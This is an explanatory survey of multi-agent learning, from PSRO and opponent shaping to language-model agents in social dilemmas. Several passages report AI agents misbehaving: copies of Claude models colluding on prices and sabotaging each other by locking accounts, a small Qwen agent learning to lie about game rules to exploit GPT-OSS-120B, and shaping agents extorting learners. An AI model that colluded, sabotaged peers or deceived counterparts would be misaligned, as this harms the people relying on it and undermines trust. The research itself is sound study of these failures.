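The stored policies stay fixed during step 4, so each new policy learns in an unchanging environment. It also meets a variety of co-players.

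In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only rock. The best response is paper, and when only rock and paper are available, the equilibrium is to play paper. The best response to that is scissors. Once the sets contain all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each with probability one third. No new policy can beat this, so the algorithm stops. Agents that respond only to the latest policy would cycle through the three moves forever.

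Several older methods are special cases with a different rule in step 3. In independent learning, the co-players always use the policy they are currently learning. Fictitious play gives all earlier policies equal weight. If the rule uses a Nash equilibrium in a mixed-motive game, the new policy may become fitted to that one equilibrium, so Lanctot and colleagues give every stored policy at least a small probability.

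"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" also reports tests of a faster approximation of PSRO, with ten levels of policies, on the same grid games. Compared with independent learning, it reduced the loss with strangers from 34.2% to 5.5% on the smallest laser-tag map and from 71.7% to 15.0% on the largest. On the largest map, pairs from different runs earned 15.90, up from 5.71 for independent learners. Pairs that had trained together earned 18.72, slightly less than the 20.15 that independent learners earned, which suggests that some of the independent learners' reward came from habits that worked only with one partner. The loss on this map was 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five, so increasing from five levels to ten helped little.

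Training against a mixture can also reduce performance where there was no problem to solve. In Pathfind, the average for pairs that had trained together fell from 108.73 to 90.15.

The main disadvantage is the amount of computing. Every new policy requires a complete run of reinforcement learning, in which the agent often has to relearn basic skills. The payoff table also grows quickly, from 100 entries for two players with ten policies each to 100,000 for five players. The faster approximation trains all levels in parallel without the table, but the agents then practise against slightly outdated copies of one another.

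### Extending the method beyond zero-sum games

PSRO is certain to approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if its best responses are exact. With mixed motives, equilibrium selection comes back inside the algorithm. Suppose the two delivery robots start with a policy that goes half the time. The best response is to wait, so each robot's set now contains the random policy and waiting, and the small game is:

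| | B acts at random | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts at random** | −1.5, −1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| **A waits** | 0.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium A acts at random and B waits, and in another the roles are reversed. If the solver picks the first and keeps to it, A next learns to go every time, and B yields from then on. The solver's arbitrary choice in the second round determines which robot earns 3 and which earns 1, and another run might reverse the result.

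*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with joint PSRO, which replaces the players' separate meta-strategies with one probability distribution over combinations of policies. Before each game, a trusted device draws a combination and privately tells each player which policy to use. In equilibrium, no player gains by ignoring the device. Marris and colleagues choose the equilibrium that spreads probability as evenly as the incentives allow, which is always unique.

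Joint PSRO provably reaches a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, depending on the version, for any number of players and any mix of motives. This takes exponentially long in the worst case, but it was much faster in tests. In one game, where a smuggler bargains with a sheriff who may search the cargo or accept a bribe, joint PSRO found the outcome with the highest total payoff. The tests used no reinforcement learning because all the games were small enough to compute exact best responses.

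Joint PSRO suits a designer who trains all the agents and can supply the device. Marris and colleagues point out that the agents still have to agree on the distribution the device draws from, and the device needs everyone's payoffs as input. Agents from rival developers would lack both the agreement and the payoff information, so they could still fail when they meet.

Most later work makes the method more efficient or its results easier to inspect. *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2024) stores all the policies of joint PSRO in one neural network, so new policies can reuse skills from old ones. It keeps the convergence guarantee as long as the network reproduces each policy exactly. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes each best response as a readable program. That work focuses on two-player zero-sum games, though the method could apply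 more widely.

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) reduces the number of games needed for step 4. Ordinary PSRO runs separate practice games for each player. The paper's method records one set of games between the current meta-strategies and uses it to train new policies for all the players.

The simplest version ran into the same problem as the agents in the button game. The recorded games contain only what the current policies do, and a better policy may need to act in situations they never reach. In a tiny poker game, the recordings covered everything and the method worked well. In a larger one, Leduc poker, the method stopped improving while ordinary PSRO kept getting harder to exploit. Bighashdel and colleagues then had the players follow the new, half-trained policies for part of the recording. This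 brought the results close to those of ordinary PSRO, with half as many training episodes.

They also proved that in two-player zero-sum games, if the players follow something other than the meta-strategy a fraction δ of the time, the result is within ε + 2Rδ of an equilibrium. Here ε is the error in the best responses and R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoff. This guarantee is of little use at δ = 0.5, the setting that worked best, because the second term then equals R, and no player could ever gain more than R by changing its policy. The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments, which used zero-sum poker and games between opposing teams. The method reduces the computation PSRO needs, but nobody has yet shown how well it works with mixed motives.

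### Opponents trained to find the gaps

The partners in Lanctot and colleagues' experiment were strangers, but none had learned to look for weaknesses. In Go, researchers have trained opponents that do, and these reliably beat the strongest programs, which learn by self-play and are far better than any human. The opponents practise against a frozen copy of a program until they find positions it misjudges. They don't have to be good at Go in general, and human players can learn to copy their strategies.

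In a two-player zero-sum game, a player that follows an equilibrium loses nothing against strangers. An agent trained by self-play can still lose to them because self-play only approximates an equilibrium, and the approximation can be poor in positions that two similar players rarely create.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for Go programs: practice from positions typical of the known attacks, repeated rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other, and a different type of neural network. Practice against known attacks worked well against those attacks, but none of the defences withstood newly trained opponents. Training such an opponent took much less computing than training the defender.

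Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. A human who understood the original trick could deal with the variations easily, but the programs apparently learned to recognise particular examples instead of the general pattern. Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only against an equally strong opponent that judges positions the same way has little reason to explore the positions it misjudges.

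Go is a relatively easy setting for a defender because it has fixed rules, a limited number of legal moves and a clear goal. In a mixed-motive game, an agent also has to decide whether unfamiliar behaviour is an attack, a mistake or an offer to cooperate.

### Language models that meet other models

Developers increasingly use language models as agents, and these agents may interact with models from other companies. Pairing them resembles cross-play, but the comparison with jointly trained agents is limited because the models in the following studies were trained separately, mostly on human text. Two models may cooperate badly because they have different tendencies, even if neither has become fitted to a partner. They may also coordinate well without having played together before, because they learned from similar text.

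Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested four older open-weight models: Llama-3 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 32B and 72B. Each pair played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. When the models had to answer with only an action, the three larger ones always cooperated with copies of themselves, while the smallest defected almost every time.

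The three larger models also cooperated with one another in every round. But when any of them played the smallest model, both players defected almost every time, each cooperating only about twice in 50 rounds. A larger model that earned 150 points with a copy of itself therefore earned roughly 50 with the smallest model.

The larger models reacted sensibly and, unlike the unconditional cooperator at the start of this section, were not easy to exploit. The smallest model also defected with a copy of itself, so its behaviour with the others is not a sign of overfitting. The experiment shows that models that always cooperate in self-play can stop cooperating entirely when one partner changes.

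The models' behaviour also depended heavily on wording. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" and presented the game neutrally, the larger models cooperated with their copies only 36–52% of the time, while the smallest model's cooperation rate rose from 2% to 72%. The mixed pairings all used the original words, so the same models might well behave differently together in a dilemma that doesn't look like the textbook one. When asked to reason step by step, the larger Llama model almost always defected, even with its own copy.

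In the battle of the sexes, by contrast, different models usually agreed. Eleven of the twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on the first player's favourite option, whichever model played first. That option was also listed first in the prompt, so either fact could explain the choice. This shared habit always favoured the same side, but separately trained reinforcement learners would not have had it.

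Models from different developers can also differ in how well their cooperative strategies survive. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked models from four Chinese companies to describe aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One separate model turned all the descriptions into programs, so that differences in coding skill would not affect the comparison. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated groups of twelve agents, four of each type, in which successful types spread until only one type remained.

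Under the standard prompt, the aggressive type took over in the following shares of 500 runs:

| Model | Without errors | With 10% of moves reversed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 44% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 28% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% |

Results differed between the companies' models, but occasional errors changed them much more. With errors, Qwen3-Max went from the lowest share to the highest, so its result without them would have been a poor guide to a noisier setting. Each company's strategies played only among themselves, and Zúñiga Bolívar leaves mixed groups to future work, so we can't tell from these figures what happens when, say, a Kimi agent meets a GLM agent.

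Tests with copies of one model are also limited because the copies tend to act alike. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that this can hurt the whole group. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the copies all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. When copies shared a computer system with limited capacity, each flooded it with requests to get its own jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

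The same similarity made collusion easy. Three to eight agents sold goods with identical costs, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they still used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Sellers based on different models might find it harder to collude, but Anthropic did not test such a group.

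In another experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage each other, for example by shutting down programs or locking accounts. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the rest. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or without a settlement. Every agent had to agree to a truce, so the high rate for Mythos 5 may not carry over to a group that includes an older model.

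## Agents that influence how their partners learn

An agent's actions also affect what its co-players learn. Independent learners ignore this effect, which is one reason pairs of them end up defecting against each other. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its actions or learning updates partly to influence what a co-player learns, whether that co-player is a rival or a partner. This can lead to stable cooperation, but it can also produce agents that exploit any co-player that is still learning.

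### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known shaping method, LOLA. Let θ¹ and θ² be the policy parameters of two agents, and V¹ and V² their expected returns. An independent learner changes θ¹ to raise V¹(θ¹, θ²), as if θ² were fixed. A LOLA agent maximises its return after the co-player's next learning step:

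V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²)

It assumes that the co-player is an independent learner with step size η, so that

Δθ² = η ∇θ² V²(θ¹, θ²)

For a small step, the return is approximately

V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇θ² V¹(θ¹, θ²)

The co-player's step Δθ² depends on θ¹, so agent 1 can influence it. Differentiating with respect to θ¹ gives the direction of the LOLA update:

∇θ¹ V¹ + η (∇θ² V¹)ᵀ ∇θ¹∇θ² V²

(The full derivative has one more term, because ∇θ² V¹ also depends on θ¹. LOLA drops it.)

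The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The extra term multiplies the effect of the co-player's policy on agent 1's return by the effect of agent 1's policy on the direction in which the co-player learns. It therefore favours policies that lead the co-player to learn behaviour that benefits agent 1.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, the co-player's incentive to defect grows as agent 1 cooperates more, so the extra term pushes agent 1 towards defection even faster. Shaping can help only if agent 1's policy responds to what the co-player did.

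Suppose the game repeats for a long time, and agent 1 cooperates with probability c after the co-player has cooperated and d after it has defected. The co-player cooperates with probability q in every round. If all three probabilities start at 0.5 and η is 0.1, the slopes of agent 1's average payoff are:

| | Cooperating after cooperation (c) | Cooperating after defection (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | −0.75 | −0.75 |
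| Extra term | +1.05 | −1.40 |
| LOLA update | +0.30 | −2.15 |

An independent learner would lower both probabilities. The LOLA agent raises c and lowers d because both changes make cooperation more profitable for the co-player, and this moves it towards tit-for-tat. If the assumed step size η were below about 0.07, the extra term would be too weak and c would fall as well.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents with exact gradients, using payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81% and averaged −1.06 per round, while independent learners played it with a probability of 21% and averaged −1.98. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, LOLA agents' probability of playing tit-for-tat fell to 66%. LOLA agents also converged to the equilibrium of matching pennies,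 a zero-sum game in which the independent learners never converged.

Each agent had an incentive to use LOLA, whichever method its partner used. Switching from independent learning to LOLA raised an agent's average payoff from −1.99 to −1.28 against an independent learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA agent.

### The faults of LOLA

The extra term requires second derivatives, which are noisy when agents estimate them from samples. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that the computation required also grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the method is impractical for language models.

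A LOLA agent also needs the co-player's parameters, or an estimate of them from its behaviour. Foerster, Chen and colleagues compared true and estimated parameters in the Coin Game. An agent in this game gains 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2 points. With the true parameters, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour. With estimates, the share was about 60%, while independent learners collected coins regardless of colour.

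A more basic fault appears when both agents use LOLA, because each wrongly assumes that the other is an independent learner. Suppose two factories each earn twice their own output and lose the square of their combined output to pollution. Independent learners that start with equal outputs settle at 0.5 each and earn 0. LOLA agents with η = 0.1 settle at 0.625 each and lose 0.31. Each raises its output because it expects the other to cut back, but neither does. The result is not an equilibrium, because either factory would earn more by reducing its own output.

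*COLA* (Willi et al., 2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because LOLA agents try to shape others without accounting for how others might shape them. Assuming a more sophisticated co-player doesn't necessarily help. When Foerster, Chen and colleagues matched a LOLA agent with one that correctly assumed its co-player used LOLA, the two averaged −1.14 and −1.17, slightly less than two ordinary LOLA agents did.

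COLA tries to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, restore the term that LOLA drops and blend LOLA with a more stable method that anticipates the co-player's step without trying to influence it. Both remedies still differentiate through the co-player's learning step.

### Several updates as one long game

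Some shaping methods avoid these derivatives by grouping several episodes into one long episode. The co-player updates its policy after each ordinary episode, while the shaping agent updates only at the end of the long one, to maximise its total reward. The shaping agent can therefore learn to accept an early loss that teaches the co-player to cooperate later. As long as the co-player's learning rule stays the same, the shaping agent has an ordinary single-agent problem, because the changes in the co-player are part of its environment.

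An early method of this type, M-FOS, uses one network to play and another to adjust how the first plays. A later method, SHAPER, combines both roles in a single recurrent network whose memory carries over between episodes. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) also uses a single network with a long memory, and corrects an error in how earlier methods assign credit.

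The error arises because co-players usually learn from a batch of B games played in parallel. One action in one game has only about a 1/B share in the co-player's next update, but this update changes the co-player's behaviour in all B games. The method of Meulemans and colleagues, COALA-PG, therefore credits an action with

(remaining reward in the same game and episode) / B + (average reward over all B games in later episodes)

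COALA-PG adds up the effects of all the actions in the batch instead of averaging them. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode, which obscures the effect of an action on the co-player's learning. Meulemans and colleagues trained the same kind of network with each rule in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in groups that also contained independent learners. Agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other, while the M-FOS groups ended up defecting.

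### Extortion

Maximising reward against a learner need not lead to fair cooperation. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player X can force a fixed relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever its co-player Y does:

(X's payoff − 1) = χ × (Y's payoff − 1)

The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection. If the extortion factor χ is above 1, X always gains χ times as much as Y from any improvement on that outcome. For χ = 3, one strategy that achieves this is:

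| Previous round | Probability that X cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds on average. X then earns 3.73 per round and Y earns 1.91. If Y always defects, X soon defects permanently too, and both earn 1 per round. Y's best reply is therefore to cooperate every time, even though X gets most of the benefit. There is a limit to how much X can demand, because as χ grows, Y's best payoff approaches 1 and its reason to cooperate disappears.

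Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with χ = 1. An agent that learns to reward cooperation and punish defection may therefore end up with a fair strategy or an extortionate one.

Press and Dyson simulated a co-player that repeatedly made small changes to raise its own payoff against a fixed extorter with χ = 5. In all ten runs shown, the co-player ended up with 1.59 and the extorter with 3.94. A co-player that understood the situation could refuse to cooperate, lowering both payoffs, in the hope that the extorter would reduce its demand, but this cannot work if the extorter never changes its strategy.

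Two extorters with fixed strategies do badly together because each strategy forces its own gain to be χ times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) found that extortion doesn't last in a large population for this reason, although it can help the population move from defection to Pavlov. Between two separate populations, extortion can benefit the one that adapts more slowly. In the paper's model of hosts and the symbionts living inside them, hosts that evolved more slowly received more than 90% of the gains from cooperation. The long-game methods create a similar difference in speed, because the shaper updates less often than its co-player.

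### How mutual extortion becomes cooperation

If the best policy against a learner is extortion, it is surprising that agents trained to influence each other often cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues explain this in three steps, where a learning-aware agent is one trained to take account of its co-players' updates:

1. A learning-aware agent that trains with an independent learner learns to extort it. This happens even if the learning-aware agent starts by always defecting, because it can observe how its actions change the other's behaviour.
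2. When two agents that have learned extortion train together, each makes it profitable for the other to cooperate more. Unlike Hilbe and colleagues' fixed extorters, they keep learning, so both become cooperative.
3. In a mixed group, both pressures act at once. Games against independent learners pull an agent away from defection and towards extortion, while games against other learning-aware agents turn extortion into cooperation.

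Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. None updated during a long episode, so none could observe another's learning or discover that rewarding cooperation leads to more cooperation. The short-sighted independent learners were therefore necessary for the learning-aware agents to cooperate fully.

The same trained agent can also behave very differently with different partners. Meulemans and colleagues trained agents in mixed groups to play the prisoner's dilemma. These agents cooperated with one another but extorted independent learners. They weren't told which type of partner they had, so they had to infer it from how the partner played.

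This account also explains why LOLA agents sometimes cooperate. A LOLA agent can simulate one or more of its co-player's learning steps, starting from the co-player's current policy. If it simulates only a few steps, the simulated learner still resembles the real co-player, which is also trying to shape its partner's learning. Both pressures are then present, and the agents cooperate. If it simulates many steps, the simulated learner becomes much easier to influence than the real co-player, so only the pressure towards extortion remains.

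Meulemans and colleagues tested this with up to 20 look-ahead steps. Pairs that looked far ahead earned little because the two agents tried to extort each other. They had not learned to defect unconditionally, since when a new independent learner trained against one of these policies, the policy extorted it. Adding more of the ordinary gradient, which treats the co-player as fixed, improved the pairs' results.

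Most of this evidence comes from exact gradients in a two-player game where players remember only the previous round. Experiments with sampled gradients support it, but each used only five seeds. In one of these, a two-player version of Clean Up, learning-aware agents shared the cleaning fairly evenly with each other but got independent learners to do more of it. The independent learners still earned more with learning-aware agents than with agents trained by the other methods.

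### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Advantage Alignment, which works without second derivatives or long episodes. It uses each agent's advantage, which measures how much an action's return exceeded the return the agent expected. The method assumes that the co-player tends to choose actions with high expected returns. An agent can therefore encourage one of the co-player's actions by acting afterwards in a way that raises the co-player's return from it.

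In an ordinary policy gradient, agent 1's advantage determines how strongly its action in round t is reinforced. Advantage Alignment replaces it with

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum is positive if earlier rounds went well for agent 1. The extra term then reinforces actions that benefit agent 2. If earlier rounds went badly, it reinforces actions that harm agent 2.

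For example, suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and only the previous round matters. Cooperating in the current round has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +2 for agent 2. If agent 1's advantage in the previous round was +2, the sum is 1.8. The action then gets a credit of −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1.8 = 2.24, so agent 1 learns to cooperate. If its previous advantage was −2, the credit is −4.24 and it learns to defect.

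Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues proved that LOLA's update can take a similar form, and that Advantage Alignment preserves the game's Nash equilibria. With more than two agents, the formula in Duque, Ciuca and colleagues' *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) adds up the extra term over all co-players. The sum over agent 1's past is the same for every co-player, so it doesn't show which one caused a loss.

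### Training language models in social dilemmas

Piche and colleagues tested whether language models remain cooperative after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models against copies of themselves, with each agent maximising its own reward. The standard method was a multi-agent version of GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that compares each result with the average for a group of similar attempts.

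They used three games of ten rounds each. The first was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, but with the actions renamed A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls, and each can see how much both of them value every item. The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and messages:

- Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1.
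- Each agent sends one message, which may be a lie, and then both claim a number of the 10 coins.
- If the claims add up to more than 10, the agents share the coins in proportion to their claims.
- Both hands and claims become public before the next round, so agents can respond to a lie or a greedy claim.

The agents earn the most together if the one with the winning hand takes every coin. That agent earns 100 and the other earns 0, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always claim every coin, they split the coins equally. The agent with the winning hand then earns 50 and the other earns 5, so each averages 27.5.

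Under standard training, every model learned to play greedily in all three games, though the Qwen models briefly did better in the two splitting games first. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other their hands honestly but still claimed all the coins.

Piche and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters using Advantage Alignment, and compared it with greedy agents from standard training and with cooperators trained to maximise the sum of both rewards. The average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split, over eight seeds, were:

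| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The cooperators did best together but were easy to exploit. An agent that claimed every coin with a winning hand and none with a losing one would average 25 against a greedy agent. The trained cooperators earned only 17.5, so they must often have claimed too little even with the winning hand.

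Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy agents and did much better with each other, but they took advantage of unconditional cooperators. The pattern was similar in Split No-Comm, where pairs of Advantage Alignment agents averaged 109.8, about 86% of the maximum, while pairs that always claimed everything averaged 82.5. Against unconditional cooperators, Advantage Alignment agents earned 134 and their partners earned 102.7.

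Prompting worked less well than training. When Piche and colleagues instructed an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, it mostly did so in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't achieve robust cooperation in the other two games.

### Exploiting a fixed model

Piche and colleagues also trained a new Qwen agent, using the standard method, against a frozen copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one in Trust-and-Split. It sometimes misstated the rules, claiming, for instance, that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In one exchange, its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not address whether the other agent might be lying.

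A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result after about 150 steps. Both models ran with low reasoning effort and might be harder to fool when they reason for longer. The experiments still show how an agent can learn to deceive without being told to, because deception raises its reward against a particular partner.

When a new agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent instead, it learned to cooperate. This supports the claim that the frozen agent had learned to make cooperation the best response. Piche and colleagues acknowledge that they tested robustness only against particular opponents, so the result does not guarantee robustness against every possible one.

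### How reliable the cooperation is

Pairs of Advantage Alignment agents averaged 41.6 in Trust-and-Split, but outcomes varied between seeds, and two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. In Split No-Comm, two of eight runs ended in persistent defection, and in the prisoner's dilemma, one run was unstable.

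Piche and colleagues trace these failures partly to the training software. In the bad runs, the probabilities the system assigned to the model's words during training drifted from those it had used to generate them, which led to faulty updates and garbled output. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore come from numerical problems in training language models rather than from the game having several stable outcomes.

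They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using three seeds for each version. The average rewards were:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.38 | 41.34 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.72 | 42.12 |
| Without the group comparison | 2.96 | 108.27 | 26.96 |
| Without the alignment term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.45 | 29.04 |

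Only the alignment term was necessary in all three games. Playing half the games against earlier versions of the agent prevented a collapse in Split No-Comm but made little difference elsewhere. The group comparison, which measures a result against those from other games with the same random events, mattered in Trust-and-Split, where hidden hands and free-form messages make rewards noisy. Testing in only one game would have been misleading about which parts were needed.

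The strength of the alignment term, β, also needed tuning. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest β that reliably avoided greedy play, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. When β was too large, agents could increase the alignment term by making their own results worse, since the product of two negative advantages is positive.

The prompt and training settings used for Qwen did not work for Olmo3 7B in Trust-and-Split. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps, and the model's output became malformed. Tuning the settings for Olmo3 might have prevented this, so the failure doesn't show that the method cannot work with that model.

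Piche and colleagues always paired trained agents that had the same seed number, so their results don't show whether two Advantage Alignment agents from different runs would cooperate. Stastny and colleagues found that LOLA agents from different runs often failed to cooperate in the concert game.

### Shaping for exploitation or coordination

A shaper's influence benefits its co-player in some games but not others. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts the long-game approach to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. The shaper, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, plays five episodes of 20 rounds, in five parallel games, before updating. Its prompt contains the last round and a count of all earlier outcomes. The co-player, another copy of the same model, updates after every episode and sees only the last round.

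After training, the average payoffs per round were:

| Game | Two independent learners | Shaper | Its co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the co-player earned less than the 1 per round it could have secured by always defecting. This is worse than extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, where the victim's best reply is to give in. The shaper first reduced its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the co-player cooperating, and then slowly withdrew it. By then, the co-player probably defected too rarely to discover that defecting would earn it more. Shapers also succeeded against co-players that started out cooperating about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, though they had to encourage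 the less cooperative ones for longer.

In the stag hunt, the same method helped both players. Nine out of ten pairs of independent learners settled on hunting hare, but every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag. The shaper could not gain by exploiting its partner, because it earned the most when both hunted stag.

Shaping can also make an outcome easier to predict. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each prefers that the other swerve. Independent learners settled on one driver giving way, but which one depended on the random seed, so their payoffs average 2. When one agent was a shaper, the other always gave way.

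Changing the shaper's reward can turn exploitation into cooperation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues made mutual cooperation the shaper's best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, all pairs cooperated. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs instead created an equilibrium in which it cooperated and its co-player defected. All these results come from one small model in games with two actions and no messages. Each shaper also played an independent learner, so the results don't show how two shapers would affect each other.

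### What a shaper needs to know

Advantage Alignment needs the co-player's advantages during training, and therefore the co-player's rewards. LOLA also needs these rewards, because its extra term contains the co-player's return V². Estimating the co-player's policy from its behaviour isn't enough to determine its rewards, since different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. After training, the policy acts only on its own observations.

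A developer that trains copies of its own model can easily supply both sides' rewards, as Piche and colleagues did, but rival companies may withhold or misreport their agents' rewards. For example, a seller's agent might train with a simulated buyer that values fast delivery, then meet a buyer that cares only about price. The seller's agent may offer faster delivery in return for cooperation, which gives this buyer no reason to change its behaviour.

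COALA-PG and ShapeLLM do not need the co-player's rewards or parameters because they observe how its behaviour changes. They instead need many games with a co-player that keeps learning. In COALA-PG, each long episode also starts with a newly initialised co-player. No competitor would restart its agent thousands of times to help a rival, so a developer would have to simulate the co-player and hope that the real one learns in a similar way.

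A more recent method, *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), is designed to influence co-players' beliefs about one another rather than their policy parameters. It improved behaviour in some controlled mixed-motive games, but in richer games with hidden roles, results depended heavily on the quality of the critic and the scale of the gradients.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* criticises the assumptions both main approaches make about co-players. Methods that differentiate through a learning step assume the co-player's learning rule is known, while long-game methods divide agents into fast learners and slow shapers. The agents trained in the paper's mixed pool learned to cooperate without either assumption.

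## How the mix of training partners decides the strategy learned

The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* all played the same game and used the same learning algorithm, but they learned to cooperate or defect depending on their training partners and what they knew about those partners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. In each round, two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0, and a lone defector earns 2 while its partner loses 1.

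Each learning agent was a small recurrent network that received the whole game so far as input. It played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Weis and colleagues drew each probability uniformly between 0 and 1. The agents received no label for their co-players, so they had to infer from the moves which type they were playing.

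The experiment used two learning algorithms. One was A2C, a standard actor-critic method. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the next moves and rewards, and then favours actions that lead to higher predicted rewards over the following 15 rounds. Across 10 seeds, learners of both types came to cooperate with each other. Two changes to the training conditions led them to defect instead:

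- Each agent trained with a single other learner and never met the fixed strategies.
- Each agent kept the mixed partners but received a label at the start of every game. The label gave a fixed strategy's probabilities, or marked the co-player as another learner.

The result with labels is more informative because those agents met the same variety of partners as the agents that cooperated. Variety alone was therefore not enough to produce cooperation, and the agents also needed a reason to infer whom they were playing.

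A simplified calculation shows why it is useful for an agent to infer its co-player's strategy. Suppose the agent loses 1 point whenever it cooperates and gains 2 whenever its co-player does. The co-player follows a fixed strategy that responds only to the agent's last move, cooperating with probability c after cooperation and d after defection. Ignoring discounting, steady cooperation earns the agent more than steady defection if 2(c − d) is greater than 1. If c and d are uniformly random, this holds for one strategy in eight. An agent that always defects therefore does well against most co-players but misses the gains from cooperating with the rest.

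### From adaptation to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation with the same mechanism that Meulemans and colleagues had proposed for learning-aware agents, and tested its steps separately:

1. They trained a PPI agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify a strategy during a game and move to the best response, with no change to its parameters (in-context learning).
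2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using the frozen agent's tendency to adapt to steer it into cooperating on unequal terms.
3. They trained two such extorters together. Each drew more cooperation from the other within a game, and the parameter updates then reinforced this.

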